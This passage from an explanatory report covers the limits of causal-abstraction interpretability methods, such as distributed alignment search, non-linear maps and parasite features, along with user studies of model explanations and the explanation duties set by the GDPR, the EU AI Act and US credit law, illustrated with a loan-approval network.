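When a network spreads a variable over many units that also help store other variables, swapping whole units moves too much or too little. A distributed interchange intervention uses a reversible map to convert a layer's values into new coordinates, swaps one or more of those coordinates, and converts the result back. Distributed alignment search trains this map so that the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's as closely as possible.

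Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to compare the relations within two pairs of objects, answering whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. No group of units corresponded to these steps, but the algorithm fitted after the coordinates were rotated. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the approach to Alpaca, a language model.

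### Many explanations pass

*Inducing Causal Structure* describes this kind of analysis as determining how a network actually produces its behaviour, not just how it could. If so, only one algorithm should pass the test for a given network. Méloux and colleagues checked this on networks small enough to try every possibility. Their first network computes "exclusive or" with two hidden layers of three units each. They searched for explanations in two directions.

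In one direction, they started from the network. They extracted every part that connects the inputs to the output, called a circuit, and ran each one as a separate network. Of these circuits, 85 computed "exclusive or" perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that fitted the values of each unit. More than one gate can fit the same unit. For example, a unit that adds up two yes/no inputs takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It computes "or" if both 1 and 2 count as true, and "and" if only 2 does. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with the values of its units.

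In the other direction, they started with the two rival formulas that both matched the network perfectly and looked for groups of units that could hold each formula's steps. They found 159 assignments with an IIA of 1. So by the field's standards, neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique.

The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first direction and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

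Some of these explanations conflict less than the totals suggest. The paper lists all 24 readings of one circuit, and the first two differ only in the final gate. The two gates give different results only when both inputs are 0, which never happens on an ordinary run. An interchange intervention can create that combination and so rule out one of the readings. Two locations for the same step need not conflict either, for instance if a later layer copies a value from an earlier one. The swap test also rejects many formulas. In another network, only four of the 56 formulas for "exclusive or" had a perfect assignment. But that still leaves more than one formula, and these networks have fewer than ten units.

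### With a free choice of map, almost anything passes

Distributed interventions raise a further problem, because the definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated the map may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that for any algorithm and any network some map gives perfect agreement, provided that five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
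- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different values in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the values leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

A third loan network, C, shows how such a map works. Its hidden units copy the four features, and its output unit approves if 2a + b + c is at least 3. C makes the same decisions as A and B. B's algorithm computes "a and b" and "a and c" as separate steps, but C computes neither, and no group of its hidden units passes the test for "a and b".

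A free map can make C pass anyway. Suppose the base is an applicant with no income, record or guarantor, and the value of "a and b" comes from a source applicant with an income and a clean record. The algorithm then predicts approval. The swap produces a combination of coordinates that no real applicant has, so the map can translate it back into any hidden values, including ones for which C approves, such as a = 1 and b = 5. The map does the same for every other new combination, so it is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and C only turns each entry into a yes or a no.

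The theorem does not apply to network B, which meets every condition except the second. B's hidden units are at 0 for every applicant without an income, so the hidden layer erases the difference between those with a clean record and those without. The algorithm with H depends on that difference, and no map can restore it, however complicated. B therefore does not implement that algorithm. Network A also loses information, since it merges applicants with a clean record and applicants with a guarantor. B's algorithm distinguishes between these two groups, so A cannot implement it under any map.

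Large models are less likely to offer this protection. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly loses no information about its input. They also show that training can find maps of this kind. On the task of comparing relations, the most complex maps reached an IIA above 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

A second task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear. With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched untrained language models on 100% of swaps, even though these models cannot do the task, apparently because the map had learned the task itself. The theorem does not cover these models, because they fail the fifth condition.

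Sutter and co-authors call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only simple maps may miss variables that the network stores in a complicated way, but if they allow any map, they can find almost any algorithm. Sutter and co-authors know of no principled way to set a limit in between.

### Restricting the map

The most common response is to allow only linear maps, often only rotations. This removes the lookup tables and restores some of the test's power. In a language model with 410 million weights, the non-linear maps scored almost perfectly throughout training, while the linear maps' score rose roughly as the model improved. The restriction assumes that networks store variables as directions in the space of their internal values. Geiger and colleagues report a counterexample in small recurrent networks that repeat sequences, where a vector's direction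 stores a symbol and the vector's length stores the symbol's position in the sequence. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in a pretrained language model where a variable needed a non-linear map.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can also produce false matches. Suppose that somebody adds a hidden unit to network A that copies the postcode but has no connection to the output. A linear map can replace the income unit and the postcode unit with two new coordinates, their sum and their difference. Take two applicants who both have an income and a clean record. The base lives in the district and the source does not:

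| | Income unit | Postcode unit | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with the source's sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The swap lowers the income unit to 0.5. If the output unit activates only when both inputs are 1, the network refuses the applicant. An auditor would conclude that the postcode affects decisions, although no applicant's postcode can affect them. The map has combined a direction that distinguishes applicants with an unrelated direction that controls the output. The 2026 paper calls this combination a parasite feature. It proves that a linear map can always build one if both directions exist and separate the inputs clearly enough, and that a rotation can too under stricter conditions.

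The researchers found parasite features in real language models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In one experiment, they made a model appear to follow a nonsensical grammar rule, in which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are".

A second case is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. An interpretability benchmark included the hypothesis that Llama 3.1 8B does the same. If so, inserting the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the more flexible maps found one that controlled the answer as predicted. The researchers then removed the two dimensions that the map used. The model's addition accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so addition hardly seemed to depend on them. The researchers note that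 a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence but not proof.

### Simplicity and combined tests

Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation that passes, which excludes maps that amount to lookup tables. Geiger and colleagues point out that people look for short, general algorithms, and that neural networks also seem to favour compression when they learn. But this reply assumes that the network's real mechanism is simple, which may be false of a language model with millions of overlapping heuristics. It also needs a way to weigh a map's simplicity against its score. Researchers never settled the same trade-off for probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's internal values.

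Simplicity may also not be enough to choose between explanations. It did not narrow the candidates to one in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, who ask whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. In the loan example, network B uses "(a and b) or (a and c)", even though "a and (b or c)" is shorter.

Combining several criteria works better here. The swap test shows that a part of the network can control the output in the predicted way. Removing the part tests whether it is necessary, and this test raised doubts about the carry variable. Causal scrubbing, which *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) lists as a related method, replaces internal values in ways that should leave the behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is right. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that an explanation should justify what it leaves out.

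A false explanation is less likely to pass all of these tests than to pass any one of them. But the tests can give conflicting results even when an explanation is correct. For example, if a network has two copies of a mechanism, removing one may have no effect even though the network uses both. More than one explanation may also pass every test.

### Testing on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept that, with unrestricted maps, nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm that solves its task. They still consider this a useful minimal definition of implementation, because each map gives researchers a way to control the network. But they don't think every such algorithm explains much. A good explanation should predict what the network will do in cases that played no part in finding the explanation.

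Suppose a child can compare relations between shapes and between faces. If she does this by checking each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, that algorithm describes at most how she handles shapes and faces. Researchers can test a network in the same way by fitting the map on one kind of input and then running the swaps on another.

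This reply works well against lookup tables. When Sutter, Minder and co-authors used different names for fitting and testing, the non-linear maps that had scored highly on the sentence task achieved only a low IIA. New examples with familiar names had not exposed the problem. The new inputs therefore have to differ in a way that matters, and someone has to decide which differences the algorithm should still hold across. A failure is also ambiguous, because the network may use another algorithm for the new inputs while the original explanation remains right for the old ones. The surrogates discussed earlier had a similar weakness, since a fidelity score holds only for the distribution on which it was measured.

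### Explanations up to equivalence

If several explanations pass every test, researchers can stop looking for a single one and ask which differences between explanations matter. Sun and Toneva call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method compares two networks without knowing the algorithm of either:

1. It changes parts of each network that do not affect its behaviour on the task. The resulting variants should share the original's algorithm.
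2. It measures how well a linear map can translate the internal values of one network into those of another.
3. It checks whether a variant is closer to its own original or to the other network, and repeats this many times.

The score is 0 if a variant is always closer to its own original than to the other network, and 1 if it is closer to the other network half of the time, since the comparison then does not distinguish the two networks.

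Besides the transformers they built from known programs, Sun and Toneva compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on a task like the one with Juana and Kristi. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found the two families use different circuits for the task. If the scores are right, a researcher could study a Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply the result to one with 2.8 billion.

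Equivalence in this sense is stricter than agreement on outputs. Network A assigns the same hidden values to some applicants who have different hidden values in network B, so no map can turn A's values into B's. This is a reason for the method to distinguish the two networks even though they make the same decisions.

With this approach, researchers don't have to choose between explanations that no experiment could distinguish. But it assumes that they already know which parts of a network don't matter, and that linear maps capture the relevant similarities. Whether a network implements an algorithm also depends on which maps the definition allows. If it allowed any map, nearly every network for a task would implement every algorithm for that task, and all explanations would be equivalent. Researchers also can't tell from a high score which algorithm the two networks share.

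*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) examines which differences in storage are harmless when each concept occupies a block of several internal values. It proves that two kinds of change preserve every causal abstraction built on the blocks: reversibly re-encoding the values within a block, and moving values to new positions, as long as the researcher keeps track of which values belong to which concept. Any change that goes beyond these breaks at least one abstraction.

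In their example of a harmful change, two yes/no values, x₁ and x₂, each stand for one concept. The new encoding stores y₁ = "x₁ exclusive-or x₂" and y₂ = x₂. No information is lost, but x₁ is now 0 exactly when y₁ equals y₂. To set the first concept to 0, an engineer must now copy y₂ into y₁ instead of holding one unit at a fixed value. For harmless changes, an engineer can change a whole block and expect the same effect in both encodings, even if the individual values inside the block have no meaning. The engineer must know the blocks in advance, and the theorem does not help to find them.

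## What people do with each kind of explanation, and which kind the law asks for

An explanation is useful to the person who receives it if it helps them predict the model's next decision, or notice or contest an unfair one. An explanation can match the model's internal structure exactly and still do none of these. Many experiments measure something easier, such as which explanation people like best, but people can prefer an explanation, or feel that it made everything clear, and still be unable to predict what the model will do. Mohseni and colleagues list user trust, task performance and the user's mental model (their picture of how the system works) as separate measures.

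### Which level people find useful

User studies have had mixed results on whether people need model-level explanations as well as instance-level ones, according to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025). In some studies, model-level explanations improved people's understanding and kept them from trusting the model too much, while in others they only added to the workload. The survey links this difference to the task. Model-level explanations helped when people had to judge predictions that nobody can check from the record, such as the risk that an offender will reoffend, but not when people could check a prediction by reading a text. Loan decisions are more like predicting reoffending.

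*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts about the explanations required by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The study used SHAP, a method that gives each feature a numerical contribution to the output. Most of the experts found the instance-level version helpful to some degree, while some found the model-level version completely unhelpful. But the study asked how well they understood one particular decision, which gave the instance-level version an advantage. An auditor looking for a pattern across thousands of decisions might rank the two differently.

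Fairness judgements also depend on the type of explanation. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) showed more than 160 crowd workers four types of explanation of a model that predicts reoffending. Two types described the model in general, and two described the individual case. Some types made people more confident that the model was fair, and others made it seem less fair. The types that exposed problems with the whole model were different from those that exposed unfair treatment in particular cases. In the loan example, a rule for the whole network would show that the postcode never matters, but an explanation of a single approval or refusal would not.

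A good explanation of a biased model should make people trust the model less. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a study of instance-level explanations, reports that the better people understood the explanations, the less they trusted the model. A high trust rating is therefore poor evidence that an explanation works.

### One rule or all the rules

*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct comparison of the two levels in symbolic form. The researchers trained small decision trees to predict coronary heart disease and turned them into sentences. An instance-level explanation gave the one rule that applied to a patient, while a model-level explanation listed every rule that leads to a high-risk prediction and showed which one the patient met.

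The researchers recruited 50 people online and analysed the answers of 49. Each participant saw five patients, each with a different explanation. Before and after reading each explanation, they selected the features they thought the model used. They also rated, among other things, whether they now understood how the model would behave for another patient. The easy trees had six leaves and the hard ones nine or ten. One explanation was a list of features from SHAP, in order of importance and without conditions.

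| Explanation | "I understand how the model would behave for another patient" (0 to 1) | "Longer than required" (0 to 1) | Features wrongly selected or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP list, easy tree | 0.66 | 0.16 | 12% |
| One rule, easy tree | 0.71 | 0.26 | 7% |
| One rule, hard tree | 0.67 | 0.23 | 13% |
| All rules, easy tree | 0.72 | 0.56 | 19% |
| All rules, hard tree | 0.74 | 0.52 | 30% |

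Participants made the most errors with the explanation they rated highest for understanding. The differences in ratings were not statistically significant, but participants made significantly more errors with all the rules than with one rule, and with hard trees than with easy ones.

The errors partly reflect how the researchers counted them. For a model-level explanation, the correct answer was every feature in the tree. In the paper's illustration, the fourth of four rules classifies a patient called Mr Bender as high risk. That rule doesn't mention HDL cholesterol, but the third does. A participant who selected only the features that mattered for Mr Bender would have given a reasonable answer that was counted as an error.

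Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that most participants prefer model-level explanations, but the support for this is limited because it comes from sorting participants into three groups by their answers. One group of 11 strongly preferred a single rule, and another of 16 strongly preferred the full list. The remaining 22 rated the full list highest but had the weakest preferences of the three groups. More than 80% of participants were aged 30 or younger, so few resembled real heart patients.

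### Feeling able to predict and being able to

The heart study asked participants whether they could predict the model's behaviour for another patient, but never had them try. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, did test people's understanding. They gave SHAP explanations of single outputs to 40 people in supervised sessions and to 107 crowd workers, none of them technical experts. The participants had to work out for themselves how the model behaved in general, and they rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it. Psychologists call this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and people also show it about everyday objects such as zips and bicycles.

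The illusion matters most when the model is wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with over 1,500 participants. Those who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the recommendations, even incorrect ones.

Rules that include the conditions under which they apply may reduce this overconfidence. In the anchors experiment described earlier, students who had seen one rule for the income model guessed less often than those who had seen LIME's weights, but were right more often when they did. This is some of the best evidence for symbolic explanations because it measures students' predictions rather than their opinions, but the study was small and its results were mixed.

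### Whether rules are easier to understand

Stan and colleagues write that logic rules and decision trees "align more closely with human reasoning" than highlighted pixels or lists of important features. Many researchers make the same argument for symbolic explanations. But the 2026 review of 273 studies also found that human-subject studies "are scarce" and that evaluation methods vary widely. Most of the field therefore assumes, without testing, that people understand its rules. The review recommends user studies, or test procedures designed for auditors, wherever the stakes are high.

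The heart study is a small direct test, because the SHAP list and the single easy rule came from the same tree. Participants made fewer errors with the rule (7% versus 12%) and rated it slightly higher for understanding, but neither difference was significant. Everyone saw the SHAP list first, so practice may have helped them with the rule.

Longer explanations are harder to use. In an experiment with 100 participants, Narayanan and colleagues varied the length of explanations, how often variables were repeated, and the number of "cognitive chunks", which Sivaprasad and colleagues take to be the different variables a reader has to keep in mind. Increases in all three made people slower and less satisfied.

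Unfamiliar terms cause errors even in short rules. Most of the wrong selections in the heart study involved cholesterol, because participants confused one cholesterol measure with another. Sivaprasad and colleagues suggest that participants may have been inattentive or had limited knowledge of medical terms. Rules extracted from neural networks often contain much less familiar predicates, such as a pattern of chemical bonds around an atom, or a filter that somebody has labelled "cabinets, door".

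Logical wording can also confuse people. The heart study used "even if" for conditions that seem to contradict the prediction. Mr Bender, for example, is at high risk because of his weight and alcohol consumption, *even if* he is not a heavy smoker and doesn't have high cholesterol. For the hard trees, about half or more of the participants left out the features that followed "even if", and the researchers counted this as an error. But in Mr Bender's case, leaving them out would be logically sound, because heavy smoking or high cholesterol would also have put him at high risk. His weight and alcohol consumption are therefore a sufficient reason by themselves. The participants may have understood the explanation better than their scores suggest.

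The largest tree in this study had ten leaves, and participants still misjudged 30% of the features after reading all its high-risk rules. Many of the surrogates described earlier have dozens or hundreds of rules, so experiments with short rules about smoking and weight provide little evidence that anyone could use surrogates that large.

### The right to an explanation of a decision

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people in Europe a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, such as a refusal of credit. For years, it was unclear whether this meant the logic of the system or the reasons for one result. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), an adviser to the EU's highest court argued in an earlier credit case, SCHUFA, that companies should disclose both the overall weights of the factors and the reasons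 for the particular result. An appeal court in Amsterdam required only the overall weights.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, addressed the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit standing as insufficient. The full judgment, available from the legal database BAILII, adds that the information she later received showed very good credit standing. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

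The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of both how the mechanism worked and its result. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and intelligibly, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The explanation is meant to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough, which this report calls a contrastive reason.

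If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from the right altogether.

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) contains a similar right. People can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that used a high-risk system to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article also applies when an employee decides on the basis of the system's output, whereas the Court's judgment concerned decisions based solely on automated processing. It applies only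 where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but credit applicants have had a narrower one for decades. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse an application. The federal consumer finance regulator had warned lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from this duty. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the duty remains. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require explanations of other consequential decisions.

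### Duties to document the system

Other parts of the AI Act require information about a high-risk system as a whole. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to make the system transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions describing the system's capabilities and limitations. Users here are organisations such as banks, not loan applicants. A bank that builds its own network is both provider and user.

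Article 11 requires technical documentation, mainly so that authorities can check whether the system complies with the law. Annex IV lists the contents, including the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system is meant to optimise, and how it was tested. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million can use a simplified form, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

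Annex III of the Act lists credit assessment as a high-risk use, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties in Articles 11 and 13 were due to apply to such systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The regulation did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter and applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But it did postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so it is debatable whether an applicant can already use the right. If a bank puts a network into service before 2 December 2027, the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to the bank only if the network's design changes significantly after that date. Older systems intended for public authorities must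 comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. For now, the GDPR is therefore the safer basis for a claim.

### What the bank would have to provide

Suppose that the loan network refuses an applicant who has a sufficient income but neither a clean record nor a guarantor. These explanations would probably meet each requirement:

| Requirement | Recipient | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
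| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | applicant | "We used your income, your credit record and whether you have a guarantor. With a clean record or a guarantor, you would have got the loan." |
| AI Act, Article 86 | applicant | the same, and whether the network decided alone or advised an employee |
| US credit law | applicant | "You have no clean record and no guarantor." |
| AI Act, Article 13 | bank | the rule "income and (clean record or guarantor)", with the network's accuracy and known limitations |
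| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | authorities | the same rule, with the network's design, training data and test results |

The explanation given under the GDPR combines the instance and model levels. Her contrastive reasons show what would have changed the result, and the globally sufficient set provides the list of data. Her minimal sufficient reason, the lack of both a clean record and a guarantor, would not be enough, because it omits her income, which the network also used. It is unclear from the judgment whether the bank has "used" her postcode, which the network receives but gives no weight.

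The overall weights that the Amsterdam court had in mind would help her much less. She would learn from them that income, which she already has, matters most, but not that a guarantor would be enough.

Symbolic form alone doesn't satisfy the Court's test either. Stan and colleagues describe symbolic methods as "uniquely well-suited" to transparency laws, and a short rule or a contrastive reason fits the judgment well. But the 5,900-node decision diagram compiled from the digit network is a detailed description of every step, and the Court rejected such descriptions as explanations for the person affected. The diagram could still be useful to an authority with the software to analyse it.

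None of these requirements seems to call for a structural account. Networks A and B make the same decisions, so an applicant would get the same explanation from either. They also have the same number of layers and units, so a description of their design might not show which of them computes "clean record or guarantor" as a separate step.

The words "actually applied" do matter for surrogates. Suppose the bank explains its refusals with a surrogate, the simpler rule "approve if income and clean record". The surrogate correctly reproduces this applicant's refusal, so her case doesn't lower its fidelity. But the bank would tell her she needs a clean record, which could take years to restore, when she could get the loan by finding a guarantor.
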